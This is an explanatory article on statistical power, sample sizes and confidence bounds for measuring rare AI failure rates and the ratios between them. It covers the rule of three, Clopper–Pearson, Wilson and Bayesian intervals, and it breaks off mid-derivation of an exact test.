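# Statistical power and sample size for rare AI failure rates and the ratios between them

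## Failure rates, trials and statistical power

Evaluators measure how often an AI system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. This works well when failures are common, but when a system fails only once in a thousand or once in a million runs, evaluators need a great many runs to estimate the failure rate reliably. Power analysis is a statistical method for calculating, before an experiment begins, how many runs are needed to answer its question.

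Rare failures matter because people use AI systems so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million messages occurs thousands of times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that events nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release.

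### What a failure rate describes

A trial is one run of the system, which a grader scores as a failure or not a failure. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The failure rate is the probability that a trial fails when its input is drawn from a stated distribution. An evaluator who sees k failures in n trials estimates this rate as k/n.

That probability depends on the system, the distribution of inputs, the sampling settings and the grader. The inputs are the easiest to overlook. Liu and colleagues fix a single prompt, so their rate reflects only the randomness in the model's responses to that prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and aims to estimate the rate for that population. The two rates can differ a good deal. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes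 benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which Executive Gov summarizes as performance across a broader population of similar questions.

Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, also change the failure rate. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to three quarters. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results therefore changes the quantity being measured.

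Liu and colleagues count a response as a rare event when a grader's score for it passes a threshold. The grader is usually a trained model. A stricter threshold gives a lower rate for the same responses. Graders also make mistakes, and a later section shows how badly a small grader error rate can distort the measurement of a small failure rate.

### Bounding, estimating and comparing

Evaluators ask three different questions about rare failures, and the questions need very different numbers of trials. People often confuse them.

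Bounding a rate means showing that it is below some limit. About 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%, by a shortcut called the rule of three. They don't show how far below 0.1% the rate is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the standard exact interval for a proportion, whose lower end is often zero when the true rate is small, unless the sample is extremely large.

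*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating a failure rate can miss real failure modes, while overestimating it can raise false alarms or send auditing effort to the wrong place. The margin of error has to be set relative to the rate, because a margin of 5 percentage points may be acceptable for a rate of 10% but is useless for a rate of 0.1%. McGrath and Burke (2021) give an example in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the usual formula gives a sample size of three trials, and the resulting interval contains the true rate 0.3% of the time. With a margin of 40% of the rate, the formula gives about 24,000 trials.

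Evaluators compare two failure rates to find out whether a condition changes how often the system fails. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% reliably, they need more than 20,000 trials in each condition. Passing a bounding test in both conditions doesn't show that the rates are the same. If a condition doubles a system's failure rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, there is still about a 64% chance that 3,000 trials in each condition will produce no failures at all.

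### Confidence, false alarms and power

Suppose an evaluator runs a system 500 times under ordinary conditions and 500 times with a deadline in the prompt, and sees 1 failure in the ordinary runs and 3 in the deadline runs. The observed rates are 0.2% and 0.6%, but four failures are too few to conclude that a deadline triples the failure rate.

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed rule produces from the data. Its confidence level, usually 95%, is the share of repeated experiments in which the rule's range contains the true rate. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1% for 1 failure in 500 trials, and from 0.12% to 1.7% for 3 failures in 500. Most of the first range lies inside the second.

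A test of the difference leads to the same conclusion. If the deadline makes no difference, each of the four failures was equally likely to land in either set of runs, as in four tosses of a coin. Four tosses split 3 to 1 or more unevenly 10 times in 16, or 62% of the time, so such a split is no evidence that the deadline matters. Evaluators usually allow at most a 5% probability of a false alarm, meaning a reported difference where none exists. Four failures cannot meet that standard, because even a 4 to 0 split would occur by chance 2 times in 16, or 12.5% of the time. The smallest total that can meet it is six failures, all in the same set of runs.

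So this experiment had very low power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of power in language-processing research, gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 will show one about 30% of the time. By convention, researchers treat 80% power as adequate.

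Power is much lower when failures are rare. Suppose a designer assumes a base rate (p0, the failure rate in the reference condition) of 0.2% and wants to detect a tripling with 500 trials per condition. The exact test described above, at the 5% level, has a power of about 3.5%, so it would miss a real tripling in more than 96 out of 100 experiments.

The designer can also start with a fixed number of trials and calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference or ratio that the design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With 500 trials per condition, this is an increase of between ten and eleven times, from 0.2% to a little over 2%. Miller recommends this calculation whenever the size of a test is already fixed, so that the evaluator can judge whether the test is worth running.

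Low power can also make significant results misleading. In the deadline experiment, the least extreme splits that count as significant include 6 failures against 0, 8 against 1 and 10 against 2. An evaluator who got one of these would report a ratio of five or more when the true ratio is three. Card and colleagues note that significant findings from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect, and some are in the wrong direction. They also warn against computing power afterwards from the observed result. The effect size has to come from another source, such as earlier data or the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

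### Why ratios

A rise of 0.1 percentage points increases failures by only 1% when the base rate p0 is 10%, but doubles them when p0 is 0.1%. The failure-rate ratio R, the rate under a condition divided by p0, is 1.01 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the condition multiplies the failure rate by the same factor at any base rate, an evaluator can also use R to predict its effect for a different p0.

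Engineers have long estimated the probability of human error with human reliability analysis, which developed largely around nuclear power plants. It starts with a base probability of error for a type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that applies. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) lists workload, time pressure, experience and the quality of procedures among those conditions. With a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and two conditions with factors of 5 and 2, the predicted probability is 1 in 100. HEART, a well-known method, has 38 such conditions with factors from 1.02 to 17, according to *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a 2023 review by Baweja, Coles and colleagues for the US nuclear regulator.

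The precedent is weaker than its long use suggests. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight people who develop or study these methods, and the interviewees generally attributed the multiplication to historical convention. The few studies that directly examined combined conditions tended to find that their effects add rather than multiply. Multiplying several large factors can also produce a "probability" above 1. These problems matter a great deal to anyone who multiplies two measured ratios, or who applies a ratio from an easy test, where failures are common, to real use, where they are rare. They don't affect an evaluator who only compares one condition with one base rate, because R is then just a way of expressing the result.

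### Information comes from failures

The error in an estimated rate has a simple form. With n independent trials and a true rate p, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate:

√((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) ≈ 1/√k

When failures are rare, 1−p is almost 1, so the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is approximately 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Four failures give a relative standard error of 50%, 25 failures give 20%, and 100 failures give 10%, regardless of the number of trials. Statisticians at the CDC, the US public health agency, use the same rule for death rates, calculating the relative standard error in percent as 100 divided by the square root of the number of deaths.

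When failures are rare, a small absolute standard error can still be large relative to the failure rate. A thousand trials of a system that fails half the time give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. A thousand trials of a system that fails 0.1% of the time give a smaller standard error, 0.1 percentage points, but that is as large as the failure rate itself.

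McGrath and Burke's sample sizes follow the rule closely. The margins below are for 95% intervals, so they are about twice the standard error. The failures column is the number of trials multiplied by the rate.

| Margin as a share of the rate | Failures to expect | Trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 15,000 | 15 million |
| ±40% | 24 | 24,000 | 24 million |
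| ±20% | 96 | 96,000 | 96 million |
| ±10% | 380 | 380,000 | 380 million |

In each row, the required number of failures is the same at every rate, but the average number of trials per failure rises from a thousand to a million as the rate falls. Liu and colleagues suggest that estimating the probability of a 1 in 100,000 event may take on the order of a million samples. That many samples would produce about ten failures, which still leaves a relative standard error of roughly 32%.

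Adding trials without adding failures does little for a comparison. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, simulated a test of whether a measured feature differs between events and non-events. When they held the number of events at 100 and increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000, the power levelled off well below 1. When events made up half of the sample at every size, the power rose quickly towards 1. A comparison of two failure rates is a different test, but its power is limited for the same reason. The scarce group contributes nearly all of the uncertainty, and enlarging the plentiful group cannot remove it. Extra trials do help when the goal is to put an upper bound on a failure rate, because each trial that passes lowers the bound a little.

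The uncertainty in a ratio of two failure rates comes from both rates. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/k₀ + 1/k₁), where k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of failures in the two conditions, so the condition with fewer failures contributes more of the uncertainty. The deadline experiment had 1 failure and 3, which gives a standard error of 1.15 and a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.3 to 29. If the evaluator had run 15,000 trials in each condition and seen 30 failures and 90, the observed ratio would still be 3, but the standard error of its logarithm would be 0.21 and the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 4.5. This assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated runs of the same few prompts would be equivalent to fewer independent trials.

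## Bounding a failure rate after zero or few failures

Tests for rare failures often end with no failures, even when the true failure rate is above zero. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) states the general rule that a finite run of data can support the claim that a probability is below some small value, but never that it is exactly zero. The smallest value the data can support depends on the number of trials.

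### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p and that the trials are independent. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. An evaluator chooses a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which n clean trials would be exactly that unlikely:

(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n)

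After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate is higher than this bound, a run with no failures had less than a 5% chance of happening. If the test were repeated many times, at most 5% of the repetitions would therefore have no failures and give a bound below the true rate. Replacing 0.05 with a general error rate α and solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to bound the rate at p, n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

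| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 54% more trials, while each tenfold reduction in the upper limit on the failure rate requires ten times as many. Direct testing is therefore infeasible for extremely low targets, which a later section discusses.

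For large n, the rule of three approximates this bound, 1 − α^(1/n). Because α^(1/n) equals e^(ln α / n), and e^x is close to 1 + x when x is small, the bound is close to −ln α / n. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented the rule to doctors, and statisticians also credit a 1981 note by Louis. The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative. With 20 trials it gives 15% instead of 14%, and by 300 trials the difference is negligible.

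Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, with the highest coming from a series of only about 25 patients. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix, which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible based on a single study.

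Published bounds for the same data can differ because many papers report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. After zero failures, the two-sided calculation uses α/2 in place of α, and the upper end becomes 3.69/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses this form to bound the rate of harmful answers to a fixed prompt at 99% confidence, where the numerator is 5.3. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, uses the two-sided Wilson formula, explained below, and reports an upper limit of 5.6% for 0 cases in 65 responses. The one-sided exact bound is 4.5%.

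### When some trials fail

A similar calculation works after k failures. The evaluator looks for the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = α

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. Clopper and Pearson published this construction in 1934. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have probability α. Software computes the upper end directly as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

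When failures are rare, the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number λ = np. The equation then becomes

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^k/k!) = α

If λ failures are expected in n trials and n is large, the probability of seeing at most one is approximately e^(−λ)(1 + λ). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after one failure is 4.74/n.

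| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | – |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 2.1 |

With 3,000 trials, one failure instead of none raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* plots the interval for one prompt as samples accumulate and shows similar jumps. At temperature 1.0, the model gave four harmful answers, and the ends of the interval moved abruptly.

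When an evaluator tracks several kinds of failure, applying the rule of three separately to each kind that did not appear raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. If 20 independent kinds each have a true rate just above 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one stays unseen and gets a bound below its true rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard correction, which replaces 3/n with ln(M/α)/n for M kinds. For 20 kinds the numerator is 6.0, so the same bound takes twice as many trials. Colombi and colleagues warn that the bound loses its guarantee if M counts only the kinds that did not appear. They also derive tighter bounds that use the counts of the kinds that did appear. The correction is unnecessary when no failure of any kind occurred, because the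 evaluator can then count all kinds together, and 3/n bounds their total rate and therefore the rate of each kind.

### The chance that a good system passes

A zero-failure test rarely passes a bad system, but it also rejects many good ones. Suppose the number of trials is 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, which gives 3,000 trials for a permitted rate of 0.1%. A system whose true failure rate is a fraction r of the permitted rate has 3r failures on average and passes with probability e^(−3r). It passes 22% of the time at half the permitted rate, 47% at a quarter, and 74% at a tenth. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate must be about 1/58 of the permitted rate.

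Failing such a test is weak evidence that a system's failure rate exceeds the limit, because a system with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit still fails the test one time in four.

A test that allows a few failures can distinguish good systems from bad ones more reliably, but it needs more trials. The evaluator fixes the number of allowed failures in advance and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to choose the number of trials, so that a system with a failure rate at the limit passes only 5% of the time. The pass rates below are calculated from the Poisson distribution.

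| Failures allowed | Trials for a limit of 0.1% | Passes at half the limit | Passes at a quarter | Passes at a tenth | True rate that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 47% | 74% | 1/13 of the limit |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 67% | 92% | 1/5.8 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 79% | 97% | 1/4.1 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 87% | 99% | 1/3.4 |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | 95% | 99.9% | 1/2.7 |

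Allowing the first failure helps more than allowing any later one. It requires 58% more trials, but a system then has an 80% chance of passing if its failure rate is about a sixth of the limit, rather than a thirteenth. To give a system with a failure rate of half the limit the same chance, the test has to allow 12 failures in about 19,400 trials, which is more than six times as many trials as the zero-failure test.

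The best design depends on the failure rate the evaluator expects. If the expected rate, based on earlier data, is around 1/50 of the limit, a zero-failure test needs the fewest trials, and a system with that rate will pass it 94% of the time. If the expected rate is a third of the limit, a zero-failure test is mostly a waste of trials, because the system will probably fail it and the evaluator will learn little.

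The evaluator has to choose how many failures to allow before seeing results. Suppose someone plans 3,000 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials under the one-failure rule. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A later section covers stopping rules that avoid this problem.

### Other intervals near zero

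There are several alternatives to the Clopper–Pearson interval, and the methods differ most when there are few failures. The best known alternative is the normal-approximation (Wald) interval, which is the observed rate k/n plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After zero failures, that standard error is also zero, so the interval is the single point 0. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) rejects the Wald interval because it implies certainty merely because no failures were observed.

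The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p, as √(p(1−p)/n), instead of from the observed rate k/n. It includes every p that is within z standard errors of k/n. After zero failures, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), which is about 3.84/n for a two-sided 95% interval (z = 1.96) and about 2.71/n for a one-sided 95% bound (z = 1.645).

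Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its 95th percentile is the upper bound. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

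The figures below are one-sided 95% upper bounds, multiplied by n, for large n and rare failures.

| Failures seen | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 3.91 | 4.48 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 5.54 | 6.04 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.03 | 7.51 | 5.85 |
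| 5 | 10.51 | 10.51 | 9.84 | 10.27 | 8.68 |

The uniform prior gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one extra clean trial, which is about 3/(n + 1) after zero failures. The Jeffreys bound is much lower, at about 1.92/n. If the true rate is just above that, the system has a 15% chance of completing the test without a failure, in which case the Jeffreys bound is too low. The corresponding figure for the one-sided Wilson bound is 6.7%. The Jeffreys and Wilson bounds therefore don't limit error to 5% at every true rate, though both may come close when averaged over many rates.

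In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a third common prior, with a = b = 0, under which the bound after zero failures shrinks to zero. All three priors are reputed to be neutral, and in most problems the choice between them hardly affects the result. After zero failures, the choice largely determines the result, so Winkler and colleagues deny that any of the three is neutral in that case.

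The two-sided Wilson interval has a different weakness near zero, where its lower end can be too high. Suppose a system with a true failure rate of 0.017% is tested in 1,000 trials. About 16% of such tests produce at least one failure, and even a single failure gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.0177%, just above the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 84% of the time. This error makes the system look worse than it is, so it matters only to someone who uses the lower end to show that a failure occurs at some minimum rate, not to someone setting a safety limit.

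Simulations over less extreme rates favour the Wilson interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage, meaning the share of intervals that contain the true rate, was mostly within 2.5 points of the intended 95% and never below 89%. Clopper–Pearson coverage almost always exceeded 95%, with modestly wider intervals. The study itself prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two failures and two passes to the data before applying the normal formula, and whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. When there are no observed failures, that addition is relatively large and makes the two-sided upper limit 4.6/n, compared with 3.69/n for the exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

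According to McGrath and Burke's planning figures, estimating a failure rate of 0.1% with a margin of error of 40% of that rate takes about 34,000 trials with the exact (and more cautious) Clopper–Pearson interval and about 25,000 with the Wilson interval. An evaluator who wants error bars on many different rates can reasonably use Wilson. Someone who has to show that a rate is below a limit has good reason to use Clopper–Pearson, because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is, and when there are no failures its one-sided bound requires only about 10% more trials than Wilson's.

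### How the normal approximation fails in small evaluations

Many published error bars for language models rest on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on small samples. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

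At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller evaluations. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely. It gives no useful bound when no failures were observed, because every resample then also has none. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real data from a 20-question tool-use test by the software company LangChain, where some normal intervals extended outside the possible range of 0 to 1 and others had zero width.

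The pattern was similar for comparisons between two models. In small samples, normal intervals for the difference in success rates contained the true difference less often than their stated confidence level. Intervals from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, contained the true value more often than stated. With 3 questions per model, 43.5% of the Fisher intervals were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions 1.9% still were. Bayesian intervals did well for both the difference and the odds ratio (the ratio of one model's odds of success to the other's).

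These simulations are less informative about rare failures because they draw true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so only about 1 in 100 falls below 1%. The design also favours the Bayesian interval, which assumes that same uniform distribution as its prior, so its average coverage is correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues reran the test with other distributions and with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. With a mismatched prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. None of these reruns concentrated on rates near 1 in 1,000.

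The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper limits its advice to evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, although they deny that there is any fixed threshold. For rare failures, the normal approximation is still inaccurate at much larger sample sizes. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the nominal 95% normal interval contains it, by direct calculation, 63% of the time with 1,000 trials, 80% with 3,000 and 93% with 10,000. Here too, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of trials. In McGrath and Burke's tables, coverage is 93.3% with about 15 expected failures at every rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

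Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse in large samples.

Later work supports most of this advice, with some qualifications. A review, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), summarizes the case for Bayesian intervals but adds that the analyst must be able to specify an appropriate prior. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran new simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against the bootstrap. But Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, of the kind Bowyer and colleagues propose, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This finding applies to paired comparisons and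 does not change the advice on a single failure rate.

### What the bound does not mean

The upper bound is a limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.1%, while the observed rate is 0 and the mean of the Bayesian posterior is 0.033% with a uniform prior or 0.017% with the Jeffreys prior. For a system with no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1%, ten times higher only because the system was tested less. Eypasch and colleagues likewise warn surgeons that a higher bound from a small series doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous there.

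The probability that a system meets the limit also depends on which systems people submit for testing, so the 95% confidence level is not that probability. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and some candidates fail 0.11% of the time and the rest 0.05%. The worse systems have a 3.7% chance of passing with no failures in 3,000 trials, and the better ones have a 22% chance. If nine in ten candidates are of the worse kind, about 60% of those that pass are over the limit. If one in ten is, about 2% of those that pass are over the limit, even though the test result is the same.

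The evaluator needs a prior based on real information to make a statement about the probability itself. Winkler and colleagues argue for using such a prior with the example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, which few doctors would find believable for a similar substance. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. Their posterior has an average of 0.022% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

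The example also shows how much the result can depend on the prior's shape. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 78% of reports on 167 patients would still contain no reactions, so the data are weak evidence that it is safer. Yet the posterior average fell to a seventh of its starting value. A beta prior with the same average of 0.15% but a = 1 gives a posterior average of 0.12% and a 95% point of 0.36%. Winkler and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and conclude that analysts should assess the prior carefully. Bowyer and colleagues instead prefer broad priors, because reliable prior information is usually missing and an arbitrary choice can bias the result. For a safety claim, broad priors are easier to defend when the developer who chooses the prior also benefits from a low bound.

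Using the bound as an input to another calculation can also mislead. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three authors, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. If the rate is 0.023% and the disorder affects 1 in 250,000 babies, the chance that she had it is just under 2%. Replacing 0.023% with the mean of the authors' posterior for the false-positive rate, which they based on expert advice, raises that chance to 5.3%. Using the supposedly cautious upper bound therefore understated the chance that she had the disorder.

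*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because combining its bounds gives an overly cautious result. For example, suppose a system has two safeguards that fail independently, and each has passed 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on each failure rate. If harm occurs only when both safeguards fail, multiplying the bounds gives one in a million. If the true joint rate were higher than that, the chance of two clean runs would be at most 0.25%, so the combined bound has 99.75% confidence rather than the intended 95%. If either failure alone causes harm, adding the bounds gives 0.2%, although the two clean runs already support a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the sum of the two rates.

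## How many trials it takes to detect a multiplied failure rate

Observing no failures in 3,000 trials supports the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Finding out whether some condition, such as a deadline in the prompt, doubles a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about eight times as many trials in each condition. The calculations below assume that trials are independent. Later sections cover repeated runs of the same prompt and how testing both conditions on the same prompts reduces the number of trials needed.

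### The sample-size formula

Ratios are easiest to analyse on a log scale. A doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect (ln 2 = 0.69 and ln ½ = −0.69), and the log of the estimated ratio is the difference between two independent quantities, ln(k₁/n) − ln(k₀/n).

The variance of each part follows from a linear approximation that statisticians call the delta method. If an estimated rate misses the true rate p by a small amount, its logarithm misses ln p by roughly that amount divided by p. The estimated rate has variance p(1−p)/n, so its logarithm has variance of about (1−p)/(np), which is close to 1/(np) when failures are rare. Adding the two conditions gives the variance of the log ratio:

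1/(np0) + 1/(nRp0) = (1 + 1/R) / (np0)

After the experiment, the evaluator can estimate this variance as 1/k₁ + 1/k₀.

A two-sided test at level α reports a difference when the observed log ratio is more than z_α/2 standard errors from zero, where z_α/2 is 1.96 for α = 5%. The observed log ratio varies around its true value, ln R. For it to clear that threshold 80% of the time, ln R must be a further z_β = 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting ln R equal to (z_α/2 + z_β) standard errors and solving for n gives the number of trials per condition:

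n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (1 + 1/R) / (p0 (ln R)²)

At 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, the first factor is 7.85.

| Ratio R | Trials per condition | Trials per condition at p0 = 0.1% | Expected failures, reference | Expected failures, tested condition | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 433/p0 | 433,000 | 433 | 519 | 952 |
| 1.5 | 80/p0 | 80,000 | 80 | 119 | 199 |
| 2 | 24.5/p0 | 24,500 | 24.5 | 49 | 74 |
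| 3 | 8.7/p0 | 8,700 | 8.7 | 26 | 35 |
| 5 | 3.6/p0 | 3,600 | 3.6 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.6/p0 | 1,600 | 1.6 | 16 | 18 |

If the base failure rate is 0.1% and the other condition doubles it, the variance of the log ratio is 1.5/(0.001n), where n is the number of trials per condition, and (ln 2)² is 0.48. The formula gives 7.85 × 1.5 / (0.001 × 0.48), or about 24,500 trials per condition and 49,000 in all. The expected counts are then about 25 failures in the reference condition and 49 in the other. With only 3,000 trials per condition, the expected counts are 3 and 6, and the exact test described below would detect the doubling about 9% of the time.

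The table also gives the smallest ratio detectable with a fixed number of trials. With 10,000 trials per condition and a base rate of 0.1%, an evaluator expects ten failures in the reference condition, so the smallest ratio detectable with 80% power is about 2.8.

Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes 34% more trials at any ratio. Detecting a reduction takes more trials than detecting an increase of the same factor, because the tested condition then produces fewer failures than the reference. Showing that a safeguard halves a failure rate takes 49/p0 trials per condition, twice as many as showing that something doubles it. When failures are common, the formula slightly overestimates the trials needed because it drops the 1−p terms. For a doubling from 10% to 20%, it gives 245 trials per condition, compared with 212 when those terms are kept.

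The evaluator has to guess p0 before the experiment, and guessing too high leaves the experiment with too few trials. *A new approach for sizing trials with composite binary endpoints* (Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis, 2018) describes a heart-disease trial whose planners expected 22% of one group to die, have a heart attack or return to hospital within six months. They calculated that they needed 1,720 patients. The observed figure was 19%, for which they would have needed at least 2,000. Guesses about rare failures can be off by a much larger factor. If the true base rate is 0.05% instead of the assumed 0.1%, the 24,500 trials per condition give only about 51% power to detect a doubling.

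### Power follows the number of failures

The total number of failures in the table depends only on R. Detecting a doubling takes about 74 failures whether the base rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, although the trials needed per condition rise from about 2,450 to 2.45 million. Zhong, Hartman and Zhang (2026), in *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes*, reach the same conclusion for studies of medical tests by rewriting the variance in terms of the total number of events. Precision then depends on that number and on how the sample divides between the two groups.

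In rare-event simulations by Huang and colleagues, non-events added little statistical power. When they held the number of events at 50 and increased the total sample from 1,000 to 20,000, the power of a standard correlation test rose only from 54% to 56%. When they instead held the sample at 20,000 and increased the events from 50 to 100, the power rose from 56% to 85%, and with 500 events it reached 100%. In a sample of 100,000 with 50 events, keeping all the events but only about 2,000 of the non-events lowered the power only from 57% to 54%.

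The percentages are specific to their test, but power also depends on the number of failures in a comparison of two failure rates. An evaluator who switches to prompts on which the system fails half as often needs twice as many trials to keep the same power.

### The exact test

The large-sample formula assumes that the log ratio is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when one condition has only a few failures. The exact test used earlier for the deadline experiment doesn't need this assumption because it is based on how the observed failures divide between the conditions.

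When failures are rare, the two counts closely follow Poisson distributions with means np0 and nRp0. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, show that the joint probability of two such counts is a product of two factors. One is the Poisson probability of the total, k = k₀ + k₁. The other is the binomial probability that the total divides as it did, and this is the only factor that contains information about the ratio of the two rates for a given total. With equal numbers of trials, each failure falls in the tested condition with probability

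nRp0 / (nRp0 + np0) = R / (1 + R)

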